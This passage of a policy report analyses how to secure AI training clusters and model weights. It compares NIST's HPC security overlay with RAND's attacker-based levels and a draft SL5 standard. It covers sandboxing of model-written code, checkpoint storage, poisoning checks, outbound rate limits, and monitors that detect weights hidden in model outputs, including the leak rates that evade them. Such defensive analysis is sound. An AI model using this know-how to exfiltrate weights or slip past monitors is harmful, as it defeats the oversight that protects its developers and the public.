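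The company can avoid most of this by accepting only formats that store just numbers and their labels, such as safetensors. It can also set PyTorch to load only weights and a few simple types. For older files, an engineer can convert the model on an isolated machine without credentials or network access, then put the converted copy in the company's own store. None of these steps slows training, so an exemption is harder to defend.

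### Jobs that run code a model has written

A newer kind of training job generates untrusted code. To teach a model to program, a developer may have it write thousands of programs, then run them and reward the model for those that pass a test. The overlay allows software that users write themselves, partly because they are expected to follow rules on acceptable use and secure coding. But no person reads the model's programs before they run, and the programs may take unusual approaches because training rewards whatever works. Guo and Tomlinson mention running such code in sandboxes, or isolated workspaces, but warn that programs can break out of virtual environments.

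Many of these programs don't need a GPU. The company can run them on ordinary machines, each in its own small virtual machine, away from the GPU driver and toolkit. Each virtual machine should have no cloud credentials, no connection to the fast network and no access to the parallel file system. A narrow interface can pass each program in and return the test result.

Developers also have to decide whether to give these jobs internet access. If they don't, they have to maintain internal copies of the software packages and reference material the jobs need. Cutting the jobs off is consistent with SP 800-223's assumption that only the access zone connects to outside networks. NIST made that assumption mainly to keep intruders out, but for these jobs the boundary also has to stop the program from reaching outside systems.

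## Does the data storage zone protect checkpoints and training data in object storage?

A program that breaks out of its container or sandbox is dangerous mainly because of the data it can then reach. On the language-model company's cluster, the most valuable data are the checkpoints. The training job writes them to the parallel file system, and a background process copies them to an object storage bucket. SP 800-223's storage advice mostly covers parallel file systems, but buckets control read access differently.

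### Where the permission check takes place

A typical parallel file system accepts whatever user name a compute node supplies. The center's main protection is therefore to control which machines can connect to the zone's network, which matters more than file permissions.

With a bucket, the provider checks access. To store a piece of a checkpoint, the background process sends a web request signed with its temporary credential. The provider's storage service verifies the signature, identifies the caller and compares the request with the company's policies. A policy can specify the action (storing, fetching or deleting), the objects it covers, and conditions such as which network the request must come from. If the company encrypts the bucket with a key it manages, the caller usually needs permission to use that key as well.

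The compute node's operating system plays no part in this decision, so an intruder with root on a GPU machine can't simply claim to be another user, though they can use any credentials on the machine. But if no policy restricts which networks can connect, a thief who copies an engineer's credential from a laptop can download the checkpoint from a hotel room without any traffic crossing the company's network.

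| What the intruder has | What they can read on the parallel file system | What they can read in the bucket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own machine on the storage network | Every file | Nothing without a credential |
| Root on one compute node | Usually every file | Whatever the credentials on that node allow |
| A researcher's login | That researcher's files | Whatever the researcher's role allows |
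| A cloud administrator's credential | Usually everything, by adding a machine that mounts the file system | Usually everything, by changing the policy |

### Which advice carries over

SP 800-223 recommends fine-grained control over who can read which data, and this works well for buckets because a policy can separate reading from writing. The background process only has to store checkpoints, so the company can forbid it to fetch or delete them. An intruder who takes over that process can't collect earlier checkpoints, although the current weights are still in the GPUs' memory. The training job needs to read the training data but never to change it.

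The customer automatically meets the overlay's rule that only administrators may log in to storage servers, because the customer has no storage servers to log in to.

The advice against mounting a file system outside its security boundary has no direct equivalent for object storage, because a program can use a bucket without mounting anything. The closest substitute is a policy that rejects requests from other networks, which someone has to write. Under the overlay, users connecting from outside should also go through the access zone. A bucket usually has its own internet address, so users can bypass that zone unless the company closes the other routes.

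Guo and colleagues exempt users from further authorization once they are inside the system, which could do harm if applied to object storage. An engineer who wanted the same convenience with a bucket might put one broad credential on every node. Anyone with root on any node could then read the whole bucket, as on a parallel file system.

### What a checkpoint is worth

The overlay's assumption that intermediate results have little lasting value matches the practice of many supercomputer centers. TU Dresden, for example, backs up only the file systems for home directories and projects, and warns users that it can't restore data they accidentally delete from other file systems.

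The assumption is also partly right for recovery in AI training. If the company saves a checkpoint every hour and loses the latest one, it can resume from the one before and repeat at most about two hours of work. If it loses every checkpoint, it could have to repeat weeks of work.

The assumption is wrong when it comes to keeping checkpoints secret. A checkpoint saved 90% of the way through training probably contains a model almost as good as the finished one, and it remains worth stealing after training has continued past that point. Few people would want the state of a weather simulation halfway through its run.

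A thief needs only the weights from a checkpoint to run the model. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, that is 2 terabytes. A common training setup also saves a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each, which brings the full checkpoint to 14 terabytes. The company needs all of it to resume training.

The company should therefore delete old checkpoints it no longer needs and protect the rest as carefully as the final model. If it keeps backups at a second site, as the overlay suggests for critical data, they need the same protection. Guo and Tomlinson say it is very important to categorize the security requirements of raw data, intermediate data and models, but they don't propose any categories.

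### Integrity checks on weights and training data

The overlay's integrity checks don't cover anything users manage themselves, which on a training cluster includes the weights and the training data. An attacker may be able to plant a hidden flaw in the model by altering the training data, and can do so directly by altering a checkpoint.

The company can detect changes to checkpoints and training data without the regular full scans that Guo and colleagues consider infeasible. It can hash each object when storing it and check the hash whenever a program reads the object. This is easier in object storage than in a file system because programs generally replace whole objects instead of changing a few bytes.

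Checking hashes takes a modest amount of computing time. If one processor core can hash a gigabyte per second, checking 2 terabytes of weights takes 33 minutes on one core, or about half a minute if 64 machines each check a share. The machines can check training data as they load it. The company should keep the list of hashes in a separate cloud account from the data.

A matching hash confirms only that the data haven't changed since someone computed the hash, so it can't reveal that a dataset was already poisoned when it arrived. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep chain-of-custody records from the moment data enter the data center to their eventual influence on the model's weights. Hashes and access logs can document most of this history. Showing how particular examples changed the weights is much harder, and Guo and Tomlinson don't explain how an operator would do it.

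### Recording who reads the weights

The overlay gives logging in the data storage zone a low priority, which is reasonable for training data. One pass through a one-petabyte training set stored in 100-megabyte objects involves 10 million reads, nearly all of them routine.

Checkpoints are different because programs seldom read them. A job reads one when it resumes after a failure, and researchers read one to test or release the model. A complete log of these reads would be small, and the company should be able to match every entry to a known event. An unmatched entry may be the company's clearest warning of theft.

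The company can therefore put checkpoints and training data in separate buckets, record every read of the checkpoints, and record less about the training data. The overlay allows this, since its discussion of AU-2 also tells organizations to allocate logging resources according to risk.

Object storage can produce better access records than a parallel file system because the provider itself authenticates the caller. A file system's log may show only the user name that a node supplied, which an intruder with root access could have faked. But the company often has to turn on read logging and pay extra for it.

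### How long it takes to copy 2 terabytes

Suppose an intruder gains access to the weights despite all this. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so the time needed to copy them out depends on the speed of the outbound connection:

| Outbound speed | Time to copy the weights |
| --- | --- |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

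The theft could be over before anyone read the first alert if data left at 100 gigabits per second, but at 10 megabits per second the security team would have more than two weeks to notice and cut the connection.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the argument for outbound rate limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit can work even if every other defense has failed, as long as the intruder can't raise it, so Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want hardware to enforce it. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, bases this on SC-7(10), NIST's control on preventing data theft over a network, which is not among the overlay's 288 controls.

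An operator can work out the limit from the time it needs to catch an intruder. If the security team expects to find one within 30 days, the limit for a 2-terabyte model has to be below

16 trillion bits / 2.6 million seconds ≈ 6 megabits per second.

A limit of 6 megabits per second still allows about 65 gigabytes a day, which should be ample for a training cluster's logs, charts and test results. The limit also protects large datasets, because copying 60 terabytes of training text would take more than two and a half years, although a thief might want only a small part of it.

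Such a limit works much less well for a public AI service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1-terabyte model whose ordinary daily traffic is about as large as the model. A limit high enough to serve customers would let an intruder who could use all of that traffic take the weights in roughly a day.

For a training cluster, the main difficulty is occasional large transfers, such as sending the finished model to the machines that will serve it. Thiergart and colleagues would move anything over the limit on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible, because the sites have to exchange gradients throughout the run. A less strict operator could lift the limit for one transfer to one address after two people approve it.

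On a rented cluster, the limit also has to cover the bucket, because a limit on the company's private network doesn't slow someone who downloads the weights from the bucket over the internet. Someone could also get around the limit with snapshots, copies to another cloud account or shared access tokens. The company has to close these routes before it can rely on the times in the table.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

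Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the environments where it keeps model weights. It expected to lower the limits until even an intruder who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. Setting the limits also forced the company to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

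In the accompanying report, Anthropic added that it might eventually have to restrict the weights to air-gapped networks. Neither document gives the actual limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

In addition to the limits, Anthropic requires an employee who needs access to the weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A company could apply the same rule to its checkpoint bucket, so that engineers have no standing permission to read it.

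### What a rate limit misses

The calculation assumes the thief must copy all 2 terabytes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times. The tests covered only models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, however, and the larger one lost more quality. At 16 times, the 18.5 days in the table would fall to about 28 hours, and the company would have to lower its limit from 6 megabits per second to less than 0.4 to keep its 30 days. An operator should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

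Compression also helps the defender. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, text generally compresses better than weights, so an AI service that compresses its answers can operate under a stricter limit on outgoing data. The paper suggests having the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply to the customer. Very little data then has to leave the place where the valuable weights are stored.

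A patient thief may stay below any practical limit. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can react from those that take days or weeks and those that take months or years. They suggest that the model may no longer be valuable by the end of the slowest thefts. This is plausible if the thief is a competitor who wants the latest model, but less reassuring if the thief wants a model without safeguards, because an outdated model could still help someone do harm. Preventing that kind of theft is one of Anthropic's reasons for protecting weights.

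Slow theft is also hard to detect on a public service, where an intruder can hide data in the model's answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a monitor that repeats each request on a trusted server and compares the two answers. Small numerical differences between machines sometimes change a word in an answer that contains no hidden data, so the monitor gathers evidence over many responses. It caught every simulated leak in which the attacker didn't know the random seed used to choose words, typically within 6 to 14 responses. When the attacker knew the seed, it missed some very slow leaks over 250 responses.

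The fastest leak that entirely escaped detection carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 2 terabytes would take more than 500 trillion tokens, so bulk theft would be extremely slow. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that small secrets could still leak.

Training clusters also hold small secrets that rate limits can't protect. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker can copy out a 10-megabyte archive of training code in 8 seconds and a password almost instantly. Rate limits also don't stop someone from walking out with a disk.

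### Where object storage can be stricter

A carelessly configured bucket is easier to steal from than a file system inside a laboratory's supercomputer, but a well-configured one can be harder. The company can keep the bucket's encryption key in a separate cloud account with different administrators, so that anyone fetching a checkpoint needs permission for both the bucket and the key. If the company suspects a theft is in progress, it can disable the key, which soon makes every copy still encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten snapshots.

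Because the training job still has to decrypt the weights, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to store their keys in hardware that the host machine can't read and to decrypt data only inside the accelerator. An intruder with root on the host would then see only encrypted data. They note that current commercial accelerators fall short of their requirements.

A private endpoint, combined with a policy that rejects requests from anywhere else, gives the bucket a network boundary in addition to its credential check. An attacker then needs both a valid credential and access to the right network. Most parallel file systems have only the network boundary. The policy needs careful testing because a mistake can lock out the company's own engineers or its backup software.

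Many object stores also offer retention locks, which prevent anyone from deleting or overwriting an object for a set period. In the strictest versions, even the account's administrators can't shorten that period. SP 800-223 suggests making data read-only to prevent accidental deletion, but an intruder with root access can usually reverse that setting. A retention lock is a much better defense against both sabotage and accidents.

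Retention locks conflict with the advice to delete old checkpoints, since the company can't delete a locked checkpoint until the lock expires. A reasonable compromise would be to lock recent checkpoints for about a week and the finished model for longer.

None of these settings protects the copy on the parallel file system, where root access on a single node may be enough to read the weights. The company should keep only the latest checkpoint or two there for quick restarts, and delete each older one after confirming that the bucket holds an intact copy.

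## Is a moderate baseline strong enough for valuable model weights?

Outbound limits, two-person approval and keys held in a separate account go beyond the overlay, which NIST built on its baseline for moderate-impact systems. Whether that baseline is the right starting point depends on how much harm theft of the weights would do and who might attempt it.

### How federal rules grade a system

Under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, which NIST issued in 2004, an agency grades a system by the harm that would follow if its security failed. The agency considers three kinds of failure: someone reads information they shouldn't (a loss of confidentiality), alters it (integrity), or makes it unavailable (availability). For each, it rates the likely harm as low if the effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The effect is serious if, for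 example, the organization suffers a significant financial loss or can still do its main work but much less well. It is severe if, for example, the organization suffers a major financial loss or can't do some of its main work at all, or if people die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

A later standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the worst of the three ratings:

system impact = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

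The university supercomputer running the weather simulation might rate low for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, so it is a moderate-impact system. The language-model company's cluster is harder to rate. If the weights are the company's main product, their theft could cause a major financial loss, which makes the cluster high-impact whatever its other two ratings are. A cluster holding a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is also high-impact, because the model's theft could lead to deaths. But if the company plans to publish its weights, confidentiality matters much less, and tampering becomes the main concern.

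The need for availability can also raise the rating. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls "continuity of compute" critically important to the nation because AI systems increasingly manage important work. That argument is stronger for data centers that serve models than for training clusters, where a job can usually resume from a checkpoint.

A federal agency that trained a frontier model would therefore probably have to treat the cluster as high-impact. The overlay couldn't change that, because an agency rates its system's impact first and then picks the baseline to match.

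### What the high baseline would add

SP 800-53B assigns 149 controls to the low baseline, 287 to moderate and 370 to high. One of the 83 controls that separate high from moderate is AC-10, the limit on simultaneous sessions, which the overlay already borrows. Several of the other 82 would be useful on a training cluster:

- AC-2(12) requires monitoring accounts for unusual behavior, which is one of the few ways to notice a thief with a valid credential.
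- AC-6(3) allows privileged commands over a network only where there is a compelling need. On a rented cluster nearly every privileged command travels over a network, so the company would have to justify each kind.
- AU-9(2) keeps audit records on a physically separate system, as the Isambard-AI team does with its fifth zone.
- CA-8 requires penetration testing, in which people attack the system with its owner's permission.
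- SI-7(15) requires cryptographic checks on chosen software and firmware before installation.
- SR-9 calls for a program to protect equipment against tampering, which matters on servers that pass from one customer to another.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high baseline for clusters that train frontier models and recording where the accelerators' networks need substitute measures. This advice is sensible but leaves two problems.

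A larger baseline doesn't cancel the overlay's exceptions. An operator could adopt all 370 controls, apply the overlay's guidance, and still leave traffic between nodes unencrypted and log the least in the computing zone. Anyone strengthening the baseline has to review the exceptions as well as add controls.

None of the three baselines is meant for the most capable attackers. SP 800-53B lists insiders and advanced persistent threats (skilled groups that stay inside a network for a long time) among the circumstances the baselines do not specifically address. SC-7(10), the control behind outbound rate limits, is in the catalogue but not in any baseline. An organization worried about a foreign intelligence service has to select such controls itself.

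### Levels that start from the attacker

The best-known alternative to impact levels comes from the research organization RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the attacker a system should be able to stop. They described each attacker by its people, time and money:

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Approximate resources |
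| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

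The two upper groups also have advantages that money alone can't buy, such as legal protection at home and the ability to intercept communications. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the summary, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each is for each kind of attacker. The report uses this analysis to derive a preliminary benchmark for each level, a set of measures that should roughly achieve it.

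An impact level depends on how much harm a failure would do, whereas a RAND level depends on which attackers the system must withstand. The two often rise together, because valuable things attract capable thieves, but neither can be converted into the other. No official table equates the moderate baseline with SL2 or SL3, and any such match would be a guess, since security also depends on how well an operator carries out the controls. The 2020 break-ins suggest a rough upper limit on the baseline's protection, because nothing in the overlay would reliably stop a group with a hundred times those intruders' resources.

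A later RAND report extends the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, with five matching levels. These insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 design for sites that serve trained models. The design relies on strict partitioning and on data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Jair Aguirre of RAND also presented a standard for SL3 at NIST's July workshop, according to the agenda.

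### The draft standard for SL5

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, mentioned earlier for its outbound limits, is the work closest in form to NIST's overlay. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier. They wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, partly to make it easy to adopt for organizations already using NIST's controls. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse the standard.

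The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A complete version would build on the Defense Department's rules for secret data in the cloud, which already include a high baseline.

The design centers on "weight enclaves", the only places where machines may handle the protected weights directly. Each enclave is inside a larger network with no outside connection, and each must fit within one building. Comparing selected controls shows how far this is from the HPC overlay:

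| Control | HPC overlay | SL5 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Absent | Two people approve operations on weights |
| CM-7(5), approved software | Users may run their own programs | Only tested, signed code runs in an enclave |
| SC-8(1), encryption in transit | Optional on private internal networks | Accelerators encrypt the links between them |
| PE-19(1), electromagnetic emissions | Absent | Shielded rooms and racks |

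The gap is widest for emissions. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and a skilled attacker nearby may be able to recover information from them. Thiergart and colleagues want racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion, over most of the radio spectrum. A laboratory worried about stolen passwords has no reason to buy such racks. The language-model company couldn't install them because its machines are in someone else's building.

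Moving to NIST's high baseline would close little of this gap. The SL5 draft's first nine controls cover access, software, device identity and physical protection. Only three of them are in the HPC overlay, and the high baseline contains none of the other six.

The overlay and the SL5 draft do share some controls. Both include IA-3, which requires devices to identify themselves before connecting, but the SL5 draft also calls for each accelerator to prove, with a key built into the hardware, that it is genuine and running authorized firmware. Both also include PS-3, which covers staff screening. The HPC overlay does not change that control, while the SL5 draft adds a disclosure form modeled on the government's and calls for repeat checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on a person's access.

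The two documents also agree more about researchers' code than the table suggests. Outside the enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues allow experiments with code that nobody has fully reviewed, provided it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. The overlay similarly lets users run what they like if the center limits what their programs can reach. An operator could split the computing zone in two, keeping the overlay's rule for most of the cluster and applying the stricter one only where the weights are.

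The SL5 draft would make research much harder, however. It bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so a researcher whose training run goes wrong can't simply log in and look. The draft is also untested as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data designed to sabotage a model. They count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider but leave specific measures against one to later versions.

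### The case for moderate

NIST never claimed that its overlay would stop a state attacker. Guo and colleagues call it "a robust foundation" for many organizations and invite them to customize it. In the draft, they say they chose the moderate baseline because it lets the overlay apply to a wide range of HPC systems.

This is a good reason, because most supercomputers run simulations whose results the researchers intend to publish, and their operators already resist anything that slows the machine. An overlay built on 370 controls would have led many university centers to write exceptions for controls they didn't need or, more likely, to ignore the document. The most sensitive government supercomputers, such as those that simulate nuclear weapons, follow separate rules for classified work.

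The defense is weaker for AI training, which NIST includes among the uses of these machines. Permission to add controls helps only operators who know which ones to add, and the overlay gives no example of adding controls for a system whose contents are worth stealing. Its detailed guidance mostly explains which controls an operator may relax. A small company following it in good faith could reasonably conclude that its cluster was well protected, even though the overlay does not address a thief whose main target is a 2-terabyte file of model weights.

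The moderate baseline is therefore a sensible minimum for a cluster that trains ordinary models or models whose weights will soon be public. For weights that are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or would be dangerous if stolen, an operator should start from the high baseline, remove the exceptions that expose the weights, and add controls chosen with a particular attacker in mind. SL3 seems a realistic first target because it addresses criminals and insiders, whom any valuable company has to expect, and doesn't require a new building.

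### Who has to follow the documents

NIST wrote the overlay under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) of 2014, which makes NIST responsible for security standards and guidelines for federal systems. FISMA also covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf. An agency must rate its systems and apply suitable controls, and the overlay helps it adapt those controls to a supercomputer.

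National security systems, including those that handle classified information, are outside NIST's authority unless the officials responsible for them agree. Everyone else may use the overlay voluntarily. *NIST Introduces Cybersecurity Framework for High-Performance Computing*, published by SamSearch, a service for government contractors, says the new guidelines "require alignment from federal HPC operators and vendors". This overstates the obligations of vendors, who are bound only if a contract binds them, and the force of SP 800-223, which contains no requirements.

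A private AI developer is in the same position as a vendor. Even the incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA addressed to frontier developers in October are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. The American Security Project points out that the data center industry also lacks the federal designation as critical infrastructure that would bring more coordination with agencies.

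States are beginning to impose duties that NIST can't. Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, passed in July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the act requires large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they take national standards into account. Neither law requires developers to follow the HPC overlay, but a developer that has to show its precautions were reasonable may find it useful to cite a NIST document.

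Amazon's set of zone templates is the clearest evidence of commercial interest in the HPC documents, but it doesn't show that any frontier developer renting from Amazon uses the zones. Developers' public statements about security have tended to describe attackers instead. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels to describe its recommended protections. Anthropic's protections of May 2025 were meant to stop criminals and many other groups, but not state programs that specifically target the company. Both approaches fit a framework like RAND's much better than a choice between moderate and high baselines.

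### The AI Action Plan's request

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did address the threat from state attackers. It calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, and for new technical standards for those centers (Morgan Lewis, *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout*, 2025). Accounts differ on who was to write the standards. The law firm describes NIST as working with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, while Breaking Defense says the Defense Department would lead. The plan names all of them and the National Security Council, so each account is partly right.

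A year later, NIST held its workshop on AI data center security and linked it to the plan's call. The session on standards included speakers from both schools. Thiergart and Aguirre presented the SL5 and SL3 work on the same afternoon as SP 800-239's two NIST authors.

*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* goes too far in saying that SP 800-239 "implements" the plan's call, since Guo and Tomlinson themselves conclude that established standards for AI data center security are still lacking. Guo and Tomlinson also name state-sponsored attackers among the threats, yet propose to build on an overlay with a moderate baseline. They haven't said whether the future guidelines will keep that baseline.

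Data centers that process classified intelligence are national security systems, so NIST's guidelines wouldn't apply to them without approval from the officials in charge. NIST can write a standard for commercial AI data centers, and the Defense Department can adopt it, but NIST has the least legal authority over the sites the plan focused on most.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the government go beyond writing standards and create a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The program would give the country the option of protecting AI systems from the most capable states if that became strategically important. The SL5 team is preparing its next version and working with NIST and AI laboratories on voluntary industry standards, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research training program.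 If that work succeeds, NIST's guidelines may draw on both traditions.

### NIST's separate overlays for AI systems

NIST is also writing control overlays for AI systems rather than the computers they run on. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a name NIST gave it in October to follow the president's order on terminology. The project covers five situations: using and adapting a generative model, using and fine-tuning a predictive one, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. It lists model weights among the things to protect.

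The developers' overlay would be the most relevant to a training cluster, but the project page has no draft of it. NIST published a concept paper for the whole series in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that the AI system is a moderate-impact system and that its operator has already applied the moderate baseline.

That assumption suits a bank's fraud detector or a hospital's scheduling tool. But if NIST carried it over to the developers' overlay, a company training a frontier model would find the same baseline in the guidance for its machines and the guidance for its model. The developers' overlay would be the natural place to offer a high-impact version, because only some developers hold weights that need it.

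### The Genesis Mission

The choice of baseline will soon matter inside government too. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. Under it, the Energy Department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in a shared platform for AI-driven science, with companies as partners. NIST joined in August 2026 through its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

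Ian Lee, a co-author of the overlay who works at the security contractor ShorePoint, sees the mission as a reason to adopt NIST's HPC documents. In remarks that SamSearch quotes, Lee said that connecting 17 laboratories and inviting in private partners makes the security gap the documents were written to close "even more prominent". The point is sound, although Lee's employer may benefit from that conclusion. Each new connection gives intruders another way to move from one center to the next, as they did in 2020.

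The platform could also come to need more than the moderate baseline. Because a system takes the highest of its impact ratings, one company's valuable weights could raise the rating of a laboratory machine that had previously run only open science. The laboratory could apply the high baseline to the whole machine, which would burden every other user, or keep the weights on a separate system with its own controls. The company would have to meet any security terms in its agreement with the laboratory, even though NIST's documents don't otherwise bind it.
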